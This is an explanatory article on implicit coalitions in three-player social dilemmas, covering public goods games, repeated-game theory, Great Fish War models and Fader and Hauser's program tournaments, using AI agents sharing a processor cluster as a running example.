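# Implicit coalitions: how AI agents sharing a resource cooperate when a third agent will not

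## The game three agents play over a shared resource

An implicit coalition forms when two or more agents that share a resource limit their use of it to their joint benefit, without any agreement, while another agent does not. For example, suppose three software agents, each working for a different company, run jobs on one pool of processors, which slows down for everyone as its load rises. Agent C submits as many jobs as it likes and ignores the other two. Agents A and B cannot talk to each other, and no operator sets quotas. If A and B both hold back a little, the pool runs faster, and C gets part of the benefit without holding back. If both do as C does, the pool becomes very slow. The problem for A and B is whether to hold back, by how much, and how to tell whether the other is doing the same.

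The term "implicit coalition" comes from *Implicit Coalitions in a Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fader and Hauser, 1988), which describes two tournaments between computer programs playing a three-player game. Fader and Hauser observed that two players who face an uncooperative third may do well to cooperate partially. AI researchers took up such problems later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field to study situations where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect that companies may soon deploy agents that use or manage common resources such as communication networks, web services and roads. They add that when one agent starts to over-exploit a resource, others often extract more in response, as A and B would in the cluster if they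 copied C.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the public goods game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward R if both cooperate and a punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does, since T > R and P > S, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the story about prison sentences.

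*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) extends the idea to any number of players using two conditions. The first is that a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, however many others cooperate. The second is that everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

The public goods game meets both conditions and is the usual model for three players. Each player holds one token and either contributes it to a pool or keeps it. The tokens in the pool grow by a multiplier, ρ, and all three players then receive equal shares, whether they contributed or not. With n_c contributors, in the formula that Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, use:

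- a contributor earns ρn_c/3;
- a non-contributor earns 1 + ρn_c/3.

The extra 1 is the token that the non-contributor kept. Each contributed token brings ρ/3 to every player, so the contributor loses 1 − ρ/3, the other two gain ρ/3 each, and the group gains ρ − 1. For the game to be a dilemma, ρ must therefore lie between 1 and 3, because the group would lose by contributing if ρ were below 1, and a contributor would get back more than it put in if ρ were above 3.

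With ρ = 2, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| Contributors among the other two | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In every row, a player gets 0.33 more by withholding than by contributing. If all three withhold, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if all contributed.

Players in this model contribute everything or nothing, whereas Fader and Hauser let their programs choose from a continuous range, which partial restraint requires. The payoffs also rise linearly with the number of contributors, which may not be true of real resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the commons in which everyone benefits if enough players make a sacrifice, and no one benefits otherwise. Suppose the cluster stays up as long as two of the three agents hold back, and that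 keeping it up is worth more to each agent than what it gives up by holding back. If only A and B hold back, both are indispensable, so neither gains by abandoning restraint, even if they will never meet again. Overuse by all three is also stable, since no agent can save the cluster alone. In the game in the table, by contrast, no player is ever indispensable, and a self-interested player has no reason to contribute in a single round.

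### Common-pool resources

Processor time differs from a public good because one agent's use leaves less for the others. *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture (2009), classifies goods by how much one person's use reduces what remains for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. Ostrom treats both attributes as matters of degree. A public good, such as a weather forecast, is hard to withhold from anyone, and one person's use doesn't use it up for others. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, is also hard to fence off, but every fish one boat catches leaves fewer for other boats. The cluster is a common-pool resource only while nobody enforces quotas. With quotas, processor time becomes much more like a private good.

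The incentives are still close to those of the public goods game, with restraint replacing contribution. Dawes describes a similar three-player "take some" game in which each player holds up a blue or a red poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3, but all three players, including the holder, then pay a $1 fine. Each player earns more by choosing red, whatever the other two choose, but if all three choose red they earn nothing, while each would earn $1 if all three chose blue.

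Neither game models the stock of the resource. In a fishery, heavy use this year leaves fewer fish to breed for next year, while the public goods game gives players new tokens every round. Dawes remarks that experiments with a pool that replenishes according to how the players behave have no simple mathematical description. This partly explains why most of the theory concerns public goods games, even where the author has a commons in mind.

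### What repetition makes possible

When the same agents meet round after round, a move made now can affect what the others do later. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 counts as δ today if it comes in the next round and δ² if it comes in the round after that. A payoff of 1 in every round forever, starting with this one, is worth 10 today at δ = 0.9 but only 2 at δ = 0.5. A high δ can represent a patient player or a game that is very likely to continue.

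Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for using the prospect of future rounds to encourage cooperation. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Anyone who defects against that player does well in that round but badly in the next, when the player defects in return. Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate indefinitely if neither makes a mistake, but after one accidental defection they take turns punishing each other.

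The folk theorem describes which average payoffs players can sustain when they repeat a game. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the public goods game the floor is 1, because a player can always keep its token. If the game can produce a combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its floor, then some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields those payoffs, provided δ is close enough to 1. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Everyone follows the plan that produces the payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its floor from then on. When the future counts for enough, this loss outweighs what the player could gain in a single round.

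A weakness of this argument is that punishing may hurt the punishers, who might prefer to forgive. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stricter version in which every threat must be worth carrying out when the time comes. For three or more players they needed an extra condition, which leaves room to reward those who punish. The public goods game does not need this condition because its harshest punishment is for everyone to withhold, which self-interested players would do in a single round anyway. An older theorem by Friedman, which Fudenberg and Maskin restate, covers that case. How patient the players must be depends on the payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma in the paper, cooperation becomes possible at δ = 1/2.

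The theorem shows that many outcomes can be equilibria, but not which one the players will reach or how A and B, who cannot talk, would come to expect the same one. With ρ = 2 and patient players, all three may contribute in every round and earn 2 each. A and B may contribute forever while C never does, for payoffs of 1.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The players may take turns withholding and average about 1.67 each. Or nobody ever contributes and everyone earns 1, which is an equilibrium at any level of patience. Hammond and colleagues list this multiplicity as a possible cause of conflict between AI agents, since each agent may act sensibly for an equilibrium that the others are not playing.

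If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin note that defecting in every round is then the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although experiments suggest that people often cooperate in long games with a known end.

### Three kinds of third agent

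So far C has simply been uncooperative. What A and B can do about it depends on why it behaves as it does.

An *unresponsive agent* takes its amount whatever the others do. On the cluster, this could be an indexing program with a hard-coded demand for forty processors. The standard example in game theory is a player that defects in every round, which Murase and Baek abbreviate as AllD. A and B can't change its behaviour through restraint or retaliation, so they can only plan around it.

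An *exploiting agent* reacts to the others, but only for its own gain. An example is a scheduler that submits more jobs whenever it finds idle processors. Such an agent may take whatever capacity A and B leave free, in which case their restraint benefits C and does little to speed up the pool. Unlike the indexing program, though, it might change its behavior in response to a credible threat.

A *malicious agent* accepts a lower payoff in order to harm the others. It might pay for processors and fill them with empty work so that its rivals miss their deadlines. Dawes mentions competitive experiments in which human subjects apparently wanted to minimise the payoffs of others, or at least to widen the gap between those payoffs and their own. Malice differs from what the philosopher Philip Pettit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, calls foul dealing, where a player benefits itself by hurting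 others. A job applicant who lies to get ahead of honest rivals is a foul dealer, and belongs with the exploiting agents because they would stop if lying no longer benefited them.

One or two rounds are often not enough to tell whether C is an exploiting agent, a malicious agent, or a constant defector. In a single round of the public goods game, withholding earns C the most and also harms the others the most, so exploiting and malicious agents will both withhold, and a constant defector always does. The three types behave differently only when the other agents change what they do, or when C can also harm them in a way that lowers its own payoff.

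### Why a third player changes the game

Much of the research on repeated cooperation concerns pairs, and Dawes warned against treating pairs as typical. With two players, all the harm of a defection falls on the other player, each knows what the other did, and each can directly reward or punish the other with its next move. In larger groups, the harm is spread across the other players, defectors may stay anonymous, and no player can influence another's behavior as precisely. Dawes allowed that players in groups of three or four may still have some of this influence, though less than in pairs.

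A theorem by Hamburger, which Dawes reports, helps explain the dilution. A game with evenly spaced payoffs, like the one in the table, is equivalent to each player playing a two-person prisoner's dilemma with every other player at the same time. For ρ = 2, payoffs of T = 1.17, R = 1, P = 0.5 and S = 0.33 in each pairing reproduce the table. For example, a contributor who faces one contributor and one withholder earns 1 + 0.33, the table's 1.33. But a player must make the same move in both pairings, so agent A cannot cooperate with B and defect against C, as it would like to. If A withholds to punish C, B and C each lose 0.67, even though B did nothing wrong.

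B then has to interpret A's defection, which looks the same whether A is punishing C or trying to exploit B. This confusion can destroy cooperation even when all three players mean well. Suppose they play a three-player tit-for-tat, in which each contributes only if both of the others contributed in the previous round, and C withholds once by mistake. In the next round A and B withhold, while C, who saw two contributions, contributes again. In the round after that, A and B each see that the other withheld, and C sees that both did, so all three withhold. They continue to do so until further mistakes happen to restore cooperation. After a single mistake in two-player tit-for-tat, the players would take turns withholding, so one of them would still contribute each round.

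Murase and Baek call the underlying difficulty the "observer" effect. It also defeats more careful strategies that, in a two-player game, let a player who defected by mistake make amends. With three players, C may try to make amends, but by then A and B see each other defecting. A player determined not to be exploited cannot return to cooperation while another player appears to be defecting.

Poor information makes this worse. Suppose the cluster displays only its total load. If two agents shared it, each could subtract its own jobs and know exactly what the other was running. With three, A can work out only the sum for B and C. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to games in which players see only some public result of everyone's actions. Its central condition is that, for at least some combinations of actions,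 no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of public results as a deviation by another. On the cluster, if B and C are each running some but not all of the jobs they could, ten extra jobs from either raise the total equally, and A cannot tell whose they are. If B is already running all it can and C is running nothing, B can only lower the total and C can only raise it, so A can tell which of them changed.

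## Why two agents can gain by cooperating when the third does not

Suppose that in the three-player public goods game, A and B contribute their tokens and C keeps its own. The pool holds two tokens, so with a multiplier of ρ, A and B each earn 2ρ/3, whereas each would earn 1 if nobody contributed. The pair therefore gains only if ρ exceeds 1.5. The game is a dilemma for any ρ between 1 and 3, but when ρ is between 1 and 1.5, three contributors would all gain and two would not. At ρ = 1.2, for example, three contributors earn 1.2 each, but two earn only 0.8 each.

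At ρ = 2, A and B earn 1.33 each and C earns 2.33. Each would earn 1 if nobody contributed, so A and B gain 0.33 each and C gains 1.33. In a single round, C has no reason to contribute because it always earns more by withholding. A and B are still better off both contributing than both withholding, provided that they care about their own payoffs and don't mind C earning more.

### The smallest group that gains alone

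Schelling (1973) generalized this threshold in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He studied situations where each person makes one of two choices and everyone's payoff depends only on how many people choose each. For such dilemmas, he defined k as the smallest number of people who can cooperate while everyone else defects and still be better off than if all had defected. The defectors do even better. In the three-player public goods game, k is 2 if ρ is above 1.5 and 3 otherwise. With n players, k contributors earn ρk/n each, so k is the smallest whole number greater than n/ρ.

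Schelling argued that when the number of people can change, the number who do not cooperate may matter more than k. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to spread the cost thinly, and extra ships that use the light for free do no harm. But if they want to conserve whales, the number of others who hunt without limit matters, because if there are enough of them, no number of restrained whalers can gain. Similarly, drivers who stay at home do not reduce congestion if other cars always take their place. The processor cluster is more like whale conservation than the lighthouse. A and B might gain from restraint if they share the cluster with one agent like C, but gain nothing if they share it with ten.

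The public goods game lies between these cases, because extra players reduce the return on each token. With ρ = 2, two contributors gain in a group of three, break even in a group of four and lose in a group of five.

Schelling also asked whether some of the players still face a dilemma among themselves once the choices of the rest are fixed. When ρ = 2 and C withholds, A and B still face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by withholding, but they earn 1.33 each if both contribute and only 1 each if both withhold. At ρ = 1.2 they face no dilemma, since they are better off if both withhold. C's choice doesn't affect this comparison, because a contribution from C adds ρ/3 to what A and B each earn, whatever they do.

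Allowing A and B to contribute part of a token would not change much either. If each contributes a fraction a and C contributes nothing, A and B each earn 1 + a(2ρ/3 − 1). When ρ is above 1.5, this increases with a, so they do best by contributing the whole token. When ρ is below 1.5, it decreases with a, so they do best by contributing nothing.

Real restraint often has diminishing returns. In one of Schelling's examples, a rationing scheme has commuters drive three days a week and take the train on the other two. Under his payoffs, leaving the car at home for only one day would have been better, because the second day without it hurt the commuters more than the reduced congestion helped them. Working out how much A and B should hold back therefore requires a game with diminishing returns.

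### How far the pair should hold back

In the games that Fader and Hauser designed, each player chooses a number, A, and a higher number means more restraint. In their second game, player 1's payoff for a round is

200(8 − 6A1 + A2 + A3)(A1 − 1) − 180,

and the other two players' payoffs have the same form. One way to read the formula is as the profit of a firm that charges a price of A1 for something that costs 1 to make. The firm's sales fall as it raises its own price and rise as its rivals raise theirs, and it pays a fixed cost of 180. A firm that keeps its price up therefore helps the other two.

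If all three players choose the same number A, each earns 800(2 − A)(A − 1) − 180. This is highest at A = 1.50, where each earns 20, so 1.50 is full cooperation. A player that maximizes only its own payoff, taking the others' numbers as given, chooses (14 + A2 + A3)/12. If all three do this, they end up at 1.40 and earn 12 each, which is full defection.

Now suppose that C stays at 1.40 whatever the others do.

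| A and B | C | Payoff to A and to B | Payoff to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.40 | 1.40 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.50 | 1.40 | 10 | 28 |
| 1.44 | 1.40 | 13.6 | 18.4 |

If A and B cooperate fully, they earn 10 each, which is less than they would earn by defecting as C does. But if they choose 1.44, they earn 13.6, which is more.

The figure 1.44 is the *coalition action*, the level of restraint that maximises the pair's joint payoff given what C does. To derive it, suppose that A and B choose the same number, A. In the first bracket, −6A for a player's own restraint and +A for its partner's combine to −5A, so each earns

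200(8 − 5A + A3)(A − 1) − 180.

The slope of this expression is 200(13 + A3 − 10A), which is zero at A = (13 + A3)/10. With C at 1.40, this gives A = 1.44.

The coalition action is lower than 1.50 because A and B get less back for their restraint than they would if all three cooperated. Each benefits from the restraint of one other player instead of two, and neither gains from the benefit their restraint gives C.

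A and B each earn more than they would under full defection if they share any level between 1.40 and 1.48. The best shared level is 1.44, and each loses 1,000 times the square of the distance by which they both miss it. A shared level of 1.50 is too high. A and B need only a rough idea of what C is doing, since a change of 0.10 in C's number moves the coalition action by 0.01.

Unlike the public goods game, this game has no threshold that the pair must reach before both gain from cooperating. If A alone moves from 1.40 to 1.41, it loses 0.12 and B gains 0.80. If both move, each earns 12.7 instead of 12. Small joint steps generally help both players when payoffs change smoothly and each player starts from its own best choice, because a small step away from that choice barely reduces the player's own payoff, while the partner's gain is proportional to the size of the step. In the public goods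 game, the first fraction of a token reduces the contributor's payoff as much as any later one. This reasoning depends on C not reacting.

The gain is also modest. Moving from full defection to the coalition action raises each member's profit from 192 to 193.6 before the fixed cost of 180, an increase of less than 1%. After the fixed cost, each member's profit rises from 12 to 13.6, or about 13%. C gains 6.4, four times as much as either member.

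Knowing the coalition action is not enough to predict whether A and B will choose it. Suppose C is at 1.40 and A and B each pick either 1.44 or 1.40.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 1.44 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 1.44 | 1.40 | 10.08 | 15.2 |
| 1.40 | 1.44 | 15.2 | 10.08 |
| 1.40 | 1.40 | 12 | 12 |

A and B each earn more by choosing 1.40, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both show restraint (13.6 each) than if they both choose 1.40 (12 each). This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 15.2, R = 13.6, P = 12 and S = 10.08. Taking turns to exploit each other would give them an average of 12.64 each, so steady restraint is better for both.

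In the public goods game, C always earns more beside two contributors than it would as a third contributor. Here, it earns 18.4 beside a pair at the coalition action and 20 if all three cooperate fully. By holding back only part of the way, A and B protect themselves and still leave C something to gain by joining, as long as C can expect them to move up to 1.50 when it does. If they stayed at 1.50 regardless, C would earn 28 and have no incentive to join. But the formula for the coalition action can't be used to find full cooperation, because it takes C's behaviour as given. If C did move to 1.50, the formula would put A and B at 1.45, where they would earn 22.5 each at C's expense.

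An exploiting agent helps the pair slightly in this game, because each firm can profitably charge more when its rivals do. When A and B hold back by keeping their prices high, C's best price rises a little too. The three settle at prices of about 1.441 for the pair and 1.407 for C, with payoffs of 14.2 and 18.6 respectively. On a shared stock, an exploiting agent reacts the other way and takes more when A and B hold back, because it can take what they leave.

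### A resource that regrows

Suppose a stock of 100 units regrows by 50 each round. If C takes 30 a round, A and B can take 10 each and the stock stays at 100. If they take 25 each, the stock shrinks by 30 a round and soon runs out. If C takes 50, the stock holds steady only if A and B take nothing. If C takes 60, the stock shrinks by 10 a round even if A and B take nothing, so they would only be saving units for C. A and B can therefore preserve something for themselves by taking less only while C takes less than 50.

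This arithmetic leaves out two things. Regrowth usually depends on how much stock remains, and C may change its take when the others change theirs. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, included both in a model of two countries that fish the same waters. Okuguchi soon extended it to any number of countries, according to Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. The standard version makes these assumptions:

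- The stock would settle at 1 if nobody fished. If an amount y remains after a round's fishing, the next round starts with y^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. A low α means fast regrowth. A stock of 0.25 recovers to 0.50 in one round if α is 0.5, but only to 0.29 if α is 0.9.
- An agent's payoff from a round is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one.
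- Each agent discounts future payoffs by δ per round and chooses its catch in its own interest.

In Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium, each country's catch depends on the current fish stock, not on the other country's past behavior. No country rewards restraint or punishes greed, so if A and B gain by catching less, the gain must come from the effect on the fish stock.

To find how much an agent takes, consider what a larger remaining stock is worth to it. If 1% more fish remain this round, the stock is about α% larger next round, α²% larger in the round after, and so on, and future catches grow in the same proportions. After discounting, the total weight on the future is αδ + (αδ)² + …, which adds up to αδ/(1 − αδ). Call this weight γ. Each agent then weighs the logarithm of its own catch against γ times the logarithm of what remains, and the best balance is to take 1/γ of what remains. With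 n independent agents, what remains plus n such catches must equal the whole stock, so the share left in the water is

γ/(n + γ) = αδ/(n − (n − 1)αδ).

At αδ = 0.9, for instance, γ is 9. Three independent agents each take one twelfth of the stock and leave three quarters.

If A and B choose their catches jointly and split the total equally, they face the same trade-off as a single agent, so together they take what one independent agent would. The stock is then fished as if there were two agents instead of three. At αδ = 0.9, A and B together take one eleventh of the stock, C takes one eleventh, and nine elevenths remain, so C catches twice as much as A or B.

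The next table shows when A and B gain. Because payoffs are logarithmic, a single factor can express each agent's total gain or loss over all rounds. A factor of 1.19 means that, for the agent, the coalition is equivalent to a 19% increase in every catch it would have made without the coalition. The factor is ((3 + γ)/(2 + γ))^(1 + γ) for C and half that for A and B.

| | αδ = 0.5 | αδ = 0.7 | αδ = 0.9 |
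|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's share, no coalition | 25% | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Share left, no coalition | 25% | 43.8% | 75% |
| Each member's share, with the pair | 16.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| C's share, with the pair | 33.3% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Share left, with the pair | 33.3% | 53.8% | 81.8% |
| Factor for each member | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Factor for C | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.39 |

By cooperating, A and B gain at a discount factor of 0.9, lose at 0.5 and break even at about 0.70. They benefit when they are patient and the resource recovers slowly, because what they leave unused now makes a large and lasting difference. C, which does not cooperate, gains in every case, and by much more than A or B.

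A and B can lose by cooperating because C reacts. C takes a fraction 1 − αδ of every unit they leave in the water in the same round, which is a tenth at αδ = 0.9 but half at αδ = 0.5. If C were unresponsive and kept taking 25% of the stock at αδ = 0.5, A and B could cut their catches from 25% to 18.75% each, leave 37.5% of the stock, and do as well as if all their former catches had been 12.5% larger. A pair that makes its best joint choice can never lose against an unresponsive agent, because it could always go on as before. Whether A and B should cooperate can therefore depend on whether C is unresponsive or exploiting.

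If A and B cooperate, they lose at first and gain later. With δ = 0.99 and α = 0.909, so that αδ = 0.9, three independent agents fish the stock down until it settles at 5.6% of its natural level. If A and B then form a pair, their catches fall by 45% at once and stay below the old level for thirteen rounds. The stock eventually settles at 13.4% of its natural level, and their catches end up 30% higher than before. C's catch rises by 9% in the first round and eventually reaches 2.6 times its old level. If all three cooperated, the stock would recover to 35%.

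### Which fishing coalitions are stable

Economists who study fishing agreements usually call a coalition stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. For a pair, checking the first condition means repeating the calculation in the table, because the coalition ends if either member leaves. The second condition also holds in the three-agent game. At αδ = 0.9, C has a factor of 2.39 by staying out, whereas each agent would have 2.06 if all three cooperated.

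Kwon (2006) found in *Partial International Coordination in the Great Fish War* that no coalition of more than two countries is sustainable, and that whether a pair is sustainable depends on the growth of the fish and the preferences of the countries. The three-agent case shows why the limit is so low. If one of three cooperating agents leaves and the other two carry on as a pair, the one that leaves gets a whole coalition-sized catch instead of a third of one, but the stock is smaller. It will stay only if (1 + 1/(1 + γ))^(1 + γ) is at least 3. This expression approaches 2.72 as γ grows but never reaches it, so the agent will leave however patient it is.

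Two agents find it harder to gain by cooperating when there are more outsiders, as in Schelling's whaling example. In this model, they always gain if there are no outsiders. They need αδ to be at least 0.70 with one outsider and at least 0.93 with six, according to Kwon's figures as Alderborn and Marín-Solano report them.

This test of stability is lenient because it assumes that B notices when A leaves and stops holding back. If A instead raises its catch to the level that is best for itself while B and C keep taking the same shares, then at αδ = 0.9 A takes 8.6% of the stock rather than 4.5%. A does as well as if its catches in the coalition had been 20% larger, while B does as badly as if its catches without the coalition had been 25% smaller. A and B therefore face the same temptation as in Fader and Hauser's game, and even in a "stable" fishing coalition, members still need a way to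 detect and respond to changes in each other's catch.

A coalition does better if it can move first, with the outsiders responding to its catch. Kwon found that there are then always one or two coalition sizes that are sustainable and make their members better off. In the three-agent game, a leading pair can at least avoid a loss by taking the same total catch that A and B took separately, since C would then respond as it did before. But according to the catch formulas that Alderborn and Marín-Solano derive, the pair's best choice is to take less than that only if αδ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, it takes more and C cuts back. A and B would then be cooperating with each other but not conserving the resource, so this would not be an implicit coalition in the sense used here.

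Theory thus predicts smaller coalitions than we see in practice, which economists call the puzzle of small coalitions. Differences in patience do not explain it. Breton and Keoula gave two groups of countries different discount rates in *A Great Fish War Model with Asymmetric Players* (2010) and still found no stable coalition of more than two countries when all countries move at once.

A bias towards the present can make larger coalitions stable. Alderborn and Marín-Solano gave their players an extra discount, β, which applies equally to all future rounds. A player with β = 0.8 counts everything after this round at 80% of its usual weight. They found that at αδ = 0.9 a coalition of all three becomes stable once β falls below about 0.85 if payoffs are judged without the bias, and the limit is almost the same if they are judged with it. This is surprising, because a lower δ makes cooperation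 harder. They attribute the result to the bias reducing the payoff from leaving more than the payoff from staying.

The effect is irregular in larger groups. In an example with eight players, where α = 0.96 and δ = 0.97, coalitions of two, three, four or all eight can be stable, depending on β, but coalitions of five, six or seven never are. For most values of β between 0.47 and 1, only coalitions of two are stable.

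The risk of losing a fishery altogether can sometimes keep every country cooperating. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk* (Walker, Weikard and Richter, 2015) adds a chance that the stock collapses for good, which increases as fewer fish remain. Collapse is certain below a critical level, set at 1% of the natural stock in the main calculations. The risk sometimes leads countries to take all the fish at once, before a collapse can deprive them of the catch. Where one country's departure would trigger this, Walker and his co-authors found that a coalition of all countries could be stable for any number of members.

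However, this result depends on counting only the payoffs after the stock has settled at its new level. A country that leaves the coalition and helps to empty the sea then appears to earn nothing, although it earned a good deal while doing so. When Walker and colleagues included those catches, a coalition of everyone was stable only with two players, and only if they were patient and the stock grew slowly. Likewise, in the thirteen-round example above, comparing only the settled catches would give a gain of 30% and leave out the low catches that came first. So with three agents, the threat of collapse is not enough to make C join.

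Larger coalitions are also possible if each player thinks further ahead. In the standard test, a country considering leaving assumes that the remaining members will stay together. Breton and Keoula (2010), in *Farsightedness in a coalitional Great Fish War*, assumed instead that the country anticipates the other members' next moves, including further departures. They found wide scope for cooperation under growth and discount rates that they considered more plausible than those used in earlier work.

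In the three-agent game with αδ = 0.6, each agent has a factor of 1.45 if all three cooperate. C would have 1.87 if it left and A and B kept cooperating. But a pair loses by cooperating at this value, so A and B would stop too, and C's factor would return to 1. If C foresees this, it stays. At αδ = 0.9, A and B would still gain as a pair after C left, so C can leave without ending their cooperation.

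Foresight of this kind works only if countries can detect departures. Breton and Keoula point out that countries may not have up-to-date information about the fish stock or about what others catch. In that case the conditions for cooperation are stricter, and the number and sizes of the stable coalitions change.

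## How programs formed coalitions without talking

Fader and Hauser tested the idea of implicit coalitions in two tournaments between programs that other people wrote, with 38 entries in the first and 44 in the second. Three programs played in each game, and in every round each program chose a number from a continuous range. Each could see the other two programs' past moves but could not send them messages. Entrants knew the payoff function, so they could work out the levels of full cooperation, full defection and the coalition action beforehand. The payoff function changed between the tournaments. The examples below use the second tournament's function, for which full cooperation is 1.50, full defection is 1.40 and the coalition action against a constant defector is 1.44.

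These events were modelled on two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, won both. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* lists the four principles behind its success as avoiding envy, being nice, reciprocating and keeping things simple. According to Marks's *Breeding Hybrid Strategies* (1992), Fader and Hauser wanted an effective version of tit-for-tat for three players with a continuous choice. It is not obvious how such a version would work, because a program with two rivals can't simply copy "the other player's last move" when the rivals have done different things.

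### Rules for answering two rivals at once

Some entries matched the lower of the two rivals' last moves, some the higher, and some the average. Others defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by anyone. COALITION instead classified each rival as cooperative or uncooperative. It cooperated fully if both were cooperative, defected if both were uncooperative, and moved to the coalition action if exactly one was uncooperative.

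Suppose A and B use the same rule and start at 1.50, while C plays 1.40 in every round. The table shows what A and B choose in the first four rounds and what each earns over ten rounds.

| Rule used by A and B | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Each member's total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the higher rival | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100 |
| Match the lower rival | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 118 |
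| Never forgive | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 118 |
| Match the average | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.425 | 1.4125 | 122.7 |
| COALITION | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 132.4 |

Two programs that each match the higher of their rivals keep copying each other at 1.50 and ignore C, which earns 28 a round while they earn 10. Two programs that each match the lower rival copy C instead. They end up with slightly less than the 120 they would have earned by defecting from the start, because they never recover what they lost in round 1.

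Matching the average almost works. In round 2, A and B are at 1.45, almost exactly where they should be, and earn 13.5 each. But C pulls the average down again in every round, and the rule has no way to stop at a good level, so the gap between the pair and C halves each time. COALITION stops at 1.44 and earns 13.6 a round from then on, so two rounds of partial restraint are enough to recover its round 1 loss.

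The rules also differ in how well they recover from a mistake. Suppose C plays 1.40 in the first round and 1.50 in every later round. If A and B match the lower rival, both drop to 1.40 in round 2 and stay there because each keeps matching the other, even though C has returned to 1.50. In this case the rule is no more forgiving than the one that never forgives. If A and B match the average, they climb back gradually, playing 1.45 in round 2 and 1.475 in round 3. If both use COALITION, they move to 1.44 in round 2. In round 3 each classifies both rivals, one at 1.44 and the other at 1.50, as cooperative and goes back to 1.50.

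This only works if COALITION treats 1.44 as cooperation. If it does, it avoids much of the confusion in the public goods game, where A's punishment of C looks to B like a defection. Here A can respond to C by moving part of the way down, and B can tell 1.44 from 1.40.

### What happens beside a different program

In a tournament, most of COALITION's partners run other programs. Suppose A runs COALITION, C always plays 1.40, and B matches the higher rival. In round 2, A moves to 1.44 while B stays at 1.50 and earns only 4. In round 3, B copies A's 1.44, and both earn 13.6 from then on. B has joined a coalition even though its rule doesn't refer to coalitions. A program can encourage a coalition as well as recognise one, and Fader and Hauser count both abilities as part of the same key to success.

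If B matches the lower rival, it goes to 1.40 in round 2 while A goes to 1.44. A earns 10.08 in that round, 1.92 less than it would under full defection. The loss is small, and it happens only once because A then responds to two uncooperative rivals by defecting as well.

A partner that matches the average is harder to deal with. With A at 1.44 and C at 1.40, B settles at 1.42. B then earns 14.88 a round, while A earns 11.84, slightly less than the 12 it would earn if all three defected. A gains from staying at 1.44 only if B stays above about 1.422. COALITION therefore needs a cutoff between cooperative and uncooperative moves. Partners can take advantage of A if the cutoff is too low, and A abandons partners worth keeping if it is too high.

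### The results, and why COALITION slipped

The top four entries in the first tournament all recognised coalitions. Fader and Hauser found that the ability to recognise or encourage coalitions seemed to be a key indicator of success in both tournaments.

By the second tournament, some versions of COALITION calculated the coalition action from the third player's latest move instead of using a fixed number. In the second game, such a program plays 1.44 if C plays 1.40, and 1.43 if C drops to 1.30.

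Robert Marks, of the Australian Graduate School of Management, won the second tournament with a rule slightly more restrained than the one this calculation gives. COALITION did worse than in the first. Its fixed action can't explain much of the decline, because if C plays 1.30, two programs that stay at 1.44 instead of moving to 1.43 each lose only 0.1 a round.

A more likely reason is that programs which calculate different coalition actions can misread each other. Suppose A runs COALITION with a cutoff of 1.44, B calculates its action from C's last move, and C always plays 1.30. The game then goes as follows:

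1. A and B play 1.50.
2. A moves to 1.44 and B to 1.43.
3. A sees B below its cutoff, classifies both rivals as uncooperative, and drops to 1.40. B, which saw A at 1.44, stays at 1.43.
4. B sees A at 1.40 and gives up too.

A and B had the same goal and were 0.01 apart. They earn 4.0 each at 1.40, but would have earned 4.9 each at 1.43. By failing to coordinate, each loses 0.9, nine times what it would have lost by playing the slightly wrong coalition action.

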